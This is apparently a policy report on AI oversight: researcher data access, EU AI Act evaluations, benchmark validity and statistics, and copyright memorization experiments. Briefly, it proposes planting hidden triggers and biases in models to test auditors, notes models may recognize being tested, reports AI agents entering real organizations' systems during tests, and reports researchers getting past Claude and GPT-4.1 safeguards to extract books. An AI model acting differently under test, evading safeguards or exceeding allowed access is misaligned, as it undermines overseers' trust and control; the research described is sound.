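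The contracts let the partners publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld or edited categories covering about 3–4% of conversations in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also dropped one of Oxford's questions because the question's wording had probably produced misleading results. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

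This is more access than other companies are known to have offered, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and left out its business customers. It also found the pilot slow and expensive to run. Mistakes in Claude's sorting were hard to catch because no person could read the conversations. According to the Anthropic appendix, Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question forces it to name one.

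European privacy law lets researchers obtain chat data without a company's permission. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the data that a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people online, showed them how to request their ChatGPT histories, and asked them to donate the results. They received 138,000 conversations dating back to December 2022, more than five times as many as the Observatory has. But volunteers from a crowdsourcing site are hardly typical, and 60% of these preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. To protect the volunteers, the researchers won't share the data and will delete it within three years of the project's end, so nobody else will be able to check their analysis.

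### What outsiders can now demand

European law gives the strongest powers to the Commission. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and lets it request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. University researchers appointed as experts could therefore see more of a model than they could on their own.

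The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act, also provides for independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risk. It says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. As of January 2026, evaluators typically got limited access, limited technical information and little time. If the Commission wants to define "appropriate", it could reasonably start with the levels in the table.

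According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Those audits will raise the same question of how much the auditor may see.

None of these rules gives university researchers the right to study a closed model on their own initiative. A researcher who suspects a problem that neither the Commission nor an auditor is looking for still depends on the company to grant access.

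### Comparing levels of access by experiment

Much of the argument over access is about how many flaws each level would reveal, and researchers could measure this. One team would plant known flaws in a set of models, such as a hidden trigger, a political bias or a dangerous skill that further training brings back. Other teams, with equal time and money, would look for the flaws using queries alone, queries plus fine-tuning, or the full weights. They would rotate among the levels so that one team's skill didn't distort the result. A separate group would try to steal the model using the same levels of access. The experiment would give regulators an estimate of how many more flaws researchers find with each step up in access, and how much the risk of theft rises.

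Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also compare real audits with the flaws that users later report. They would need to recheck their findings with newer models. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 already thought the field should move beyond query-based tests. If they were right, access that is enough for one generation of models may be too little for the next.

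## Do AI evaluations measure what regulators need to know?

An auditor with full access to a model can still run the wrong test. Suppose a law requires companies that sell hiring software to keep it free of "harmful stereotyping" but doesn't say how to measure it. The auditor has to report a number, which requires a series of choices about what the phrase should mean. Engineers have no special authority to make those choices.

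Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. Political scientists who compare democracies, for example, also have to turn a disputed idea into a score. The paper adapts a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. Most of the paper's 20 authors work at Microsoft Research.

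### From a legal phrase to a number

The framework has four levels. For the hiring law, with invented details, they might look like this:

1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by harmful stereotyping. It includes insults, the assumption that a nurse is a woman, and perhaps generalizations that happen to be statistically true.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that refers to things an observer can see. The regulator might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and two patterns. In one, the software attributes a trait to applicants because of their group. In the other, it suggests a more junior job than it suggests to an otherwise identical applicant. The definition also specifies how to combine the patterns, for instance by counting every answer that shows at least one.
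3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures that apply the definition, such as guidelines for human annotators or a classifier that looks for the two patterns.
4. The *measurements* are the results. If annotators mark 30 of 1,000 answers, the rate is 3%.

The regulator also has to choose which answers to examine. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of measuring how common stereotyping is in a search system's current US deployment. Stereotyping in 3% of answers to real users' questions would be much more worrying than stereotyping in 3% of answers to questions that an auditor wrote to provoke bias.

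Writing out the second level lets people without technical training join the argument. An advocate for disabled workers could read the definition and object that it misses answers that call disabled people "inspirational." The advocate would struggle to find that omission in a classifier's code. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third, so nobody outside the project can tell what they chose to measure. The problem also affects copyright disputes, where someone has to decide how many matching words count as memorized text.

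Systematizing a concept takes time and expertise. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tested AI assistance in two case studies and found that it made the work more feasible but had limitations. A regulator would still need people to approve the definition.

### Two stereotyping benchmarks that disagree

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both contain pairs of sentences, and the score depends on which sentence the model rates as more likely. One StereoSet pair changes the description of a mother from "overbearing" to "accomplished." CrowS-Pairs changes the group instead of the description, as in a pair that describes a discovery as surprising from a female astrophysicist or from a male one.

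StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs cover different groups. StereoSet's four domains are gender, race, religion and profession, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). CrowS-Pairs has nine categories, including age and disability, which its creators adapted from a US government list of categories that employment law protects.

In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) used the same scoring method to test two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, on the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs benchmarks. A model with no preference would favor the stereotyping sentence in 50% of pairs. The models tied on StereoSet, where each favored it in 60.8% of pairs, but differed on CrowS-Pairs, where the figure was 60.5% for BERT and 64.1% for RoBERTa.

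The benchmarks diverge at the second level of the framework, where their creators gave only broad definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who wrote and checked the sentences had to fill in the rest, and Wallach and colleagues point out that they may have disagreed about whether a true generalization counts as a stereotype. A more basic problem for the hiring law is that both benchmarks test which sentences a model rates as likely, not how software treats applicants.

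### Content, criterion and construct validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of validity, three of which are the most useful for checking a regulator's test.

Content validity is how well a test covers the relevant material. StereoSet has no age category, so it has poor content validity for a law that protects older workers.

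Criterion validity is how well scores agree with a real outcome or an established standard. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms based on its score on a reasoning benchmark. This makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores also fill in forms more accurately, which anyone with a set of completed forms could check.

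A test has weaker construct validity when it measures something besides the intended concept. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that scores on some mathematics tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. Those scores may partly reflect familiarity with the numbers. Researchers usually check construct validity by comparing a test's scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree when the tests measure the same concept and differ when they measure different concepts. If a stereotyping classifier flags the same answers as a rudeness classifier, it is probably detecting rudeness.

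A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. A regulator should therefore write down the claim it needs to support before choosing a test.

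Criterion validity can't be checked for some of the most serious risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework to tests of properties that might lead people to lose control of AI systems, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, but it omits this check because there is no established standard to compare the scores with. Regulators can find out whether a reasoning test predicts success at tax forms by having models fill some out, but they can't wait for a series of disasters to learn whether a loss-of-control test works. They therefore have to rely more on the other kinds of evidence.

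### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the creators of language model benchmarks deal with these problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for words such as "benchmark" and "language model," which left 2,189. An AI model narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers picked the final 445. One reviewer per paper then answered a standard set of questions about what the benchmark claimed to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

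The reviewers found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. In total, about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, because people disagree about concepts such as "harmlessness," and a benchmark that states one view is more useful than one that states none.

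Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever test items were easy to get.

These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies develop and release without peer review, and those probably matter more to regulators than most conference papers.

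Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a logic puzzle also requires a complicated answer format, a model can solve the puzzle and still fail.
3. Use representative test items. A mathematics exam that bans calculators has convenient numbers, so it won't predict how a model handles awkward ones.
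4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused datasets, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test items in training. Keeping some items secret helps.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyze the errors, to see whether models fail for the reason the test intends.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining why its tasks and scores support the claim.

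They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They think it needs more justification as a test of general logical reasoning.

A regulator could use the same checklist before adopting a test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of concluding that a model has a doctor's expertise from its score on multiple-choice medical exams. Applying the eighth recommendation should reveal that mistake, because whoever proposed the exam would have to explain how it relates to treating patients.

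### What a score of 85% can show

Missing statistics matter most when a rule sets a pass mark. Suppose a regulator requires 88% accuracy, and a system answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, which is 85%. If the questions are a random sample of those the system will face, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percentage points either way. The system's accuracy over all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The test can't show that the system clears 88%, and it can't show that it falls short either. The regulator would need about 545 questions before a score of 85% ruled out a true accuracy of 88%.

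The regulator also has to decide whether it would rather risk passing a system that falls short of the standard or failing one that meets it. If it passes every system that scores at least 88% on the 200 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 85% will pass about 14% of the time. A stricter rule would require the bottom of the margin of error to be above 88%, which takes about 184 correct answers. But then a system with a true accuracy of 89%, which meets the standard, would pass only about 10% of the time. A statistician can calculate these rates, but choosing between the rules is a decision about the burden of proof, and a policy center's lawyers will have more experience with such decisions.

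The same arithmetic applies to the stereotyping benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, so if we treat the BERT and RoBERTa scores as independent, the 3.6-point gap between them is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce.

The margin of error doesn't include every kind of error. With convenience sampling, a test of 100,000 questions could give a very narrow margin around the wrong number. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) reports that small changes to question wording can also change the results substantially, and that scores on one difficult question-answering benchmark varied noticeably across ten runs even with the wording fixed. A rule with a pass mark should therefore specify the number of runs as well as the number of questions.

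### Lessons from cars, aircraft and drugs

Other industries also had to develop reliable tests, often after people had died. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from them. Its authors, who include Wallach, Salaudeen and Bommasani, come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

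The first lesson Weidinger and colleagues draw from other industries is that tests should track what happens in real use. Engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it, and drug companies run early trials before giving a drug to many patients, but both industries keep collecting evidence after that. After the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, a US database of reported side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation, and officials adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. AI evaluations rarely come close to real use. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

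The second lesson is to keep revising both the concept and the test. Car safety efforts first focused on bad drivers. As deaths kept rising, they turned to seat belts and car design, and European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues suggest breaking up AI concepts in a similar way. For misinformation, researchers could check a model's outputs for accuracy, run experiments on whether people believe them, and study separately how false statements spread.

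Their third lesson is that testing needs institutions and money. Older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even with two companies waiving theirs, and 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. A university group could run one such test but might struggle to repeat it for every new model.

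However, the American car safety agency needed to enforce standards as well as take good measurements, and recalls removed millions of defective vehicles and tires from the road. AI testers without comparable power behind them should expect the same methods to achieve less.

One objection to comparing AI with cars, aircraft and drugs is that those products are stable. An approved pill contains the same molecule next year, but a company can update its chatbot overnight. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge other differences: companies design generative AI for an open-ended range of uses, the same question can produce different answers, and long relationships between people and chatbots may create risks that appear only over time. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognize that it is being tested.

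This is a good argument against approving a model once and leaving it alone, but a weaker one against the monitoring that drug regulators do after approval. That monitoring exists because patients and doctors use drugs in ways the trials didn't cover. An AI regulator would also need a rule about which updates require a new test.

### Estimating validity from the scores themselves

Some researchers are trying to measure validity statistically. If scores on certain tests rise and fall together across many models, those tests may measure the same underlying ability. Psychologists have long studied human abilities this way. But larger language models tend to score higher on almost everything, so the "ability" may be little more than the model's size.

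Kearns (2025) proposes a solution in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in February 2026. Its statistical model assumes that a language model's size affects a small number of abilities, and that those abilities, plus some random error, produce the scores. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on size-related trends. It also removed the dominant factor that had mostly been a proxy for size.

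Results like these can show that several tests measure something in common, but not what it is. One way to work that out is to use a nomological network, a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the 2026 paper with the tax form example, recommends writing down the theory first, designing benchmarks for each task in it, and revising the theory or the benchmarks when the scores don't fit. This would take longer than analyzing an existing leaderboard, but a regulator would know what the resulting score was meant to measure.

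### Two sound studies may not add up

A regulator rarely has one study that covers everything from the model to the person it affects, so it usually has to combine several. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that sound studies can't automatically be combined, even if they seem to be about the same thing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes mistakes on 5% of the questions in a legal benchmark, and a law firm finds that its lawyers catch 80% of the mistakes in draft memos. Together, these figures suggest that mistakes reach clients in 1% of cases. But the benchmark may have supplied the legal texts, while the firm's product has to find them, and the lawyers may have been checking memos by junior colleagues, whose mistakes differ from the model's. If the product makes mistakes on 17% of questions and lawyers catch half of them, mistakes reach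 clients in 8.5% of cases, even if both original studies were correct.

Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or made-up information, because the tools looked up real sources. Reynolds cites a realistic figure from an independent evaluation, which found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds recommends comparing five things when connecting two studies: what they tested, on which population, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. If any of these differ, someone has to provide evidence that the difference doesn't matter. The developer usually has the benchmark results and the customer has evidence of how the system is used, so neither can do this alone. A law that puts all the testing duties on the developer will leave some of the evidence uncollected.

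### Foreign policy, where almost nobody is testing

Governments also use AI themselves, sometimes where mistakes could contribute to a war. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, written for the second technical AI governance workshop in Seoul, Pozniak and Sania (2026) of Harvard's Belfer Center looked for research that evaluates AI for foreign policy work. They screened 79,954 records, mostly the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to April 2026, and found 12 relevant papers. Five dealt with real foreign policy questions, such as whether language models escalate simulated crises or show bias about disputed territories. The other seven used strategy games, mostly *Diplomacy*.

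Twelve papers is 0.015% of the total, but that percentage means little by itself, since most AI papers don't concern any particular use. Counting papers on medicine or law by the same method would give a useful comparison. The search may also have missed some papers. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 records that their search terms would have excluded and found none that belonged. If those 500 were a random sample, the search could still have missed as many as 0.6% of the roughly 78,000 papers it excluded, or around 470. That many misses seems unlikely because the search terms were broad, but the check doesn't rule it out. Governments may also do classified evaluations that no search would find.

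The shortage is plausible anyway, because foreign policy is unusually hard to test. Negotiators can invent new options and may even change the rules. Governments hide what they want, so researchers often can't establish the right answer even afterward. A single decision may serve security, trade and a leader's reelection, and choosing how to weigh these is political. The best data would come from real negotiations, but that is the data governments are least willing to share.

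Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing models on small parts of a diplomat's work, such as tracking whether a country is complying with an agreement or finding ambiguous clauses in a draft, rather than ranking them by diplomatic skill. Researchers can check whether a model cited its sources accurately even if nobody can say whether its overall strategy was wise. They also propose comparing officials working alone, models working alone, and the two together. Their approach is sensible, though Reynolds's warning applies here too. A model that does well on five separate tasks may still do badly when an official combines the results under pressure.

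### Universities as measurement centers

Universities have begun to build institutions for this work. In September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up a joint center for AI measurement. According to the university's *Our Approach*, the center's researchers first define a project's goals and context. They then test the model on existing data, have technical and subject experts look for weaknesses, and finally study in the field how it affects people. Defining the goals first makes it harder to skip the second level of Wallach and colleagues' framework.

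*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which the center partly funded, describes a benchmark built for an organization of social workers in American schools. The social workers observe classrooms and use chatbots to suggest questions to discuss with teachers afterward. With their help, the researchers filled in a form describing who uses the chatbot, what makes a good question and how situations vary. A language model then wrote test prompts from the form. Six social workers compared samples of these prompts with prompts from a standard method and consistently found the new ones more realistic. That is evidence that the test resembles their work, but it doesn't yet show that a chatbot with a high score helps teachers or children.

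In October 2026, the center's research director and two colleagues also proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing AI agents. The network would also support organizations that can't afford their own tests. Later that month, according to Carnegie Mellon University, the center and Microsoft Research planned to bring together 120 people from universities, companies, civil society and government to define shared standards for evaluating agents.

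Stanford AIMS, a group that works on AI measurement, organized a workshop in San Francisco on October 9, 2026, for researchers in machine learning, statistics, psychometrics, economics and policy. Its topics included developers gaming the tests and systems changing after release, both directly relevant to the objection about stable products. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a contest the group runs, in which teams predict how AI systems will perform on questions nobody has tried on them yet. Hospitals and schools could use a good prediction method to decide whether a system suits them without paying for a full evaluation.

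### When a benchmark has legal consequences

Under European law, a benchmark can affect which duties a company has. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A poor benchmark could therefore exempt a dangerous model from the Article 55 evaluations that might have revealed the danger, or require them for a harmless one.

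The Commission could reduce both risks by asking developers to submit, with each score, the definition of what the test measures, the claim the score supports, the number of questions and runs, the margin of error, and the exact version of the system tested. None of this requires new science, and most of it would fit on a page. This information would let the Commission's experts, or a university group it appoints, see which claims the evidence can't support.

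Good scores also don't show that the testing itself was safe. In 2026, AI agents entered real organizations' systems during tests at several companies, so regulators now ask about how developers run their evaluations as well as the results.

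## Can an experiment on memorization settle a copyright claim?

Judges in copyright cases, like regulators who rely on benchmarks, now have to decide what a test result measures. Authors, newspapers and songwriters claim that AI models contain copies of their work. Nobody can read a model's weights as text, so the claim depends on experiments, most of which machine learning researchers first designed to study privacy.

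In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. When given the start of a Times article, GPT-4 had sometimes reproduced the next several hundred words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called prompting the model this way a misuse of its product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the Times might as well sue a toothpick company, since anyone who measures a toothpick precisely enough and converts the length into letters can find any article in it.

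*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that both the joke and much of the legal debate rest on a mistake about how models work. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist and James Grimmelmann is a law professor at Cornell. Their collaboration grew out of GenLaw, a 2023 workshop on generative AI and law. The workshop's report had 35 authors, including Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who later worked with Cooper on the largest experiment on memorized books.

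### What counts as memorization

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if four things are true:

1. Someone can reconstruct the text or image from the model, by whatever method.
2. The result is exact or nearly exact.
3. It covers a substantial part of the original.
4. It matches that particular item, and not just the general type.

The definition of memorization does not cover imitation. One user got an image generator to draw Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The training data contained no such picture; the model combined what it had learned from many others. The studio's lawyers might still object, because the character is easy to recognize.

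Lawyers and researchers often use "memorization" for several different things, which the paper separates.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Memorization** | A near-exact copy of a training item can be recovered from the model somehow |
| **Reconstruction** | Recovering that copy by any means, including ones that don't use prompts |
| **Regurgitation** | The model outputs the copy, whether or not the user wanted it |
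| **Extraction** | A user deliberately gets the model to output the copy |

Memorization happens during training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses the model. A company can therefore use a filter to reduce regurgitation without removing the memorized text from the model. Google Books is a rough analogy. Google scanned whole books but shows searchers only snippets, and it permanently withholds one page in ten. Its database has "memorized" the withheld pages but never regurgitates them.

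Cooper and Grimmelmann then argue that a memorized work is in the model. When GPT-4 continues a Times article, the words it adds aren't in the prompt, and the model has no other source for them, so its weights must encode them in some form. Researchers showed this most vividly with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Countless pictures could fit the name "Ann Graham Lotz," but when the researchers typed it, the model produced a slightly grainy version of one particular photograph from its training data.

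This also answers the toothpick joke. The instructions for finding an article in a toothpick must contain the whole article, and they would work equally well for an article that nobody wrote. Extraction from a model usually fails, so a success is informative. For example, a model trained only on paintings of landmarks will never output a real photograph of Abraham Lincoln, whatever the prompt.

The last step is legal and depends on the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated." A hard drive with a film on it is a copy of the film, even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the drive. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude by the same reasoning that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized.

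A memorization experiment can't by itself show that a model breaks the law. The text may be out of copyright or licensed, or the copying may be fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The amount of text copied isn't decisive either. One court found that printing "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the copyright in the film, while another found that a longer phrase from a deodorant advertisement had no copyright protection. A rule that only counts matching words would get at least one of these cases wrong.

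### How many tries it takes

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different continuation each time. Asking how often the model reproduces a passage is therefore more useful than asking whether it can.

Probabilistic extraction answers the second question. Researchers take a passage from a book, give the model the first part, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the right tokens. If the continuation has 50 tokens, that probability is

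*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

where each *p* is the model's probability of choosing the correct token, given all the tokens before it. Researchers don't have to generate thousands of answers and count the matches, because running the model over the passage once gives all 50 probabilities.

The product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *q* would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For ordinary text the model has never seen, *q* is practically zero, so a value of just 0.1% is strong evidence of memorization.

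The average number of tries per exact copy is 1/*q*, or 1,000 when *q* is 0.1%. A plaintiff may prefer to know how many tries make success likely. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 10% and solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed for a 90% chance of at least one exact copy:

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *q*).

For *q* = 0.001, that is about 2,300. For *q* = 0.5, four tries are enough.

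One reader who wanted a free book would give up long before 2,300 tries, but if a million people each sent the same prompt once, about 1,000 of them would receive the exact passage. That figure of 2,300 also assumes that the model chooses tokens at random in the usual way. In later work, Cooper and others found that a more systematic search can often recover, in a single try, a nearly exact version of a passage with a *q* of around 0.1%. The probability therefore describes a model used with particular settings, which an expert witness should specify.

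### Two hundred books and 14 models

Earlier studies mostly estimated how much of its training data a model memorizes on average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization book by book, because a copyright owner has to prove that a specific work was copied.

The experiment uses a sliding window. A program takes 100 tokens from the start of a book, gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability of the next 50. It then moves forward ten characters and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so the program tests roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's "coverage" is the share of its characters that fall within at least one continuation whose probability exceeds some threshold.

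The researchers tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included works by authors suing Meta, along with some famous and some obscure titles. The project took more than 3,000 experiments and 394 days of GPU time.

Most of the models had memorized little or none of most of the books, but the coverage figures for two books show extreme exceptions.

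| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *q* at least 1% | Same book, *q* at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *q* at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

The authors' lawsuit against Meta is named after Richard Kadrey, but no model had memorized much of his novel *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. If a company reported only the average, the figure would be accurate, but Orwell's publisher would not learn from it that the model had memorized *1984*.

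Coverage also differed between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for an Alibaba model. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorization depends partly on developers' training choices, such as whether they remove duplicate texts. That could matter in court, because a company that knowingly made memorization more likely has a weaker excuse.

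To check for false alarms, the team also ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one of these books, the most likely one had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. As a second check, the team tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, the model reproduced only famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

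These checks make the positive results convincing, but the negative ones are less so, because a low score may only mean that the test was too weak. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Testing short passages also doesn't show that anyone could get a readable book out of a model, since the tester needs half of the text to recover the other half. But the researchers did get Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their program supplied the chapter headings but no other text.

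### Why the results favor neither side

The results help copyright owners by undermining the companies' claim that models contain only statistical patterns. If a model is a copy of a book, a company that publishes the model's weights may be distributing a copy with every download. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed. For a hypothetical model that had memorized 1,000 eligible books, the maximum award would be $150 million.

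The results help companies in other ways. Many of the lawsuits are class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of thousands, and the court has to find that all their claims raise the same main questions. If a model has memorized *1984* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, someone may have to test every author's books separately. Memorization can also vary between books by the same author. A company can also argue that a user who sends thousands of prompts to get one passage is partly responsible.

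Cooper and colleagues point out that this reasoning could treat companies that publish their weights more harshly than companies that keep them secret, and they see no good policy reason for that. The paper discloses that Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but its finding that one of Meta's models contains an entire *Harry Potter* book does not favor the industry.

Commercial products have safeguards that open models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025. They gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1,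 but not in Gemini or Grok.

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, yet most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. The study shows that safeguards don't reliably prevent extraction, but not how often ordinary users receive copied text.

### Does extraction prove that the model holds a copy?

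In February 2026, three computer scientists and two law professors in Israel argued that it doesn't. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that models encode information about their training data. They object to the step from information to a legal copy, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Copyright protects original expression. Extraction tests also pick up facts, phone numbers and stock phrases, which it doesn't protect.
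2. For earlier technologies, courts asked whether someone could retrieve the work, more than whether the information was there. Standard software opens a PDF, so a PDF is a copy. An encrypted PDF arguably isn't one if nobody has the key, though it holds the same information.
3. Extraction isn't like opening a PDF. It is unreliable, and the person doing it contributes knowledge. For example, Cooper and colleagues recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from *The Great Gatsby*. Researchers can also reconstruct pictures from scans of a viewer's brain, but that doesn't establish that the brain contains a copy.
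4. American courts have usually looked for a deliberate act by the person they hold directly liable for copying. In a case about a cable company's remote recording service, the court found that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, and not the company.
5. Courts and researchers should therefore examine what a model outputs, and ask whether it is substantially similar to protected expression.

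The first point is right, and Cooper and Grimmelmann agree with it. Haviv and colleagues add that memorization tests can also miss infringement. An image generator can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a new scene, and the drawing may infringe even though it doesn't reproduce any training image.

The third step is persuasive for *Beloved*, where the tester had to supply 800 tokens at a time to recover most of the book. It is much weaker for *Harry Potter*, because someone who types a few words and gets 304 pages has contributed almost none of the content. The researchers also used only about 100 lines of ordinary code. By Haviv and colleagues' own test of retrievability, Llama 3.1 70B looks a lot like a copy of that book.

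The comparison with recording machines has a similar weakness. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already pointed out that a video recorder doesn't contain the films people record with it. The cable company's customer chose a program that came from somewhere else, whereas the text of *Harry Potter* comes from the model.

Even so, the proposal to focus on outputs has practical advantages. Judges have long experience comparing texts, and harm to an author's sales depends mostly on what users can obtain. Its main weakness is that it is little help in judging a company that publishes a model's weights, because strangers then produce the outputs on their own computers.

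### A measurement that plaintiffs wanted to cite

In September, Cooper (2026) criticized memorization research from the opposite direction in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The note isn't a reply to Haviv and colleagues. Cooper still thinks models can be copies of what they have memorized, but argues that some researchers measure memorization badly.

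The target was a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Its authors had given three commercial models extra training and reported that the models could then reproduce as much as 85–90% of copyrighted books. Current and prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about using the paper in court. Cooper argues that the headline figure is invalid, for these reasons:

1. The paper counts any match of five words or more. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches often happen by chance.
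2. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries of each passage. Suppose a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. A capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything. The authors removed only overlaps of at least five consecutive words between the prompt and the answer, so this sentence would count as memorized.
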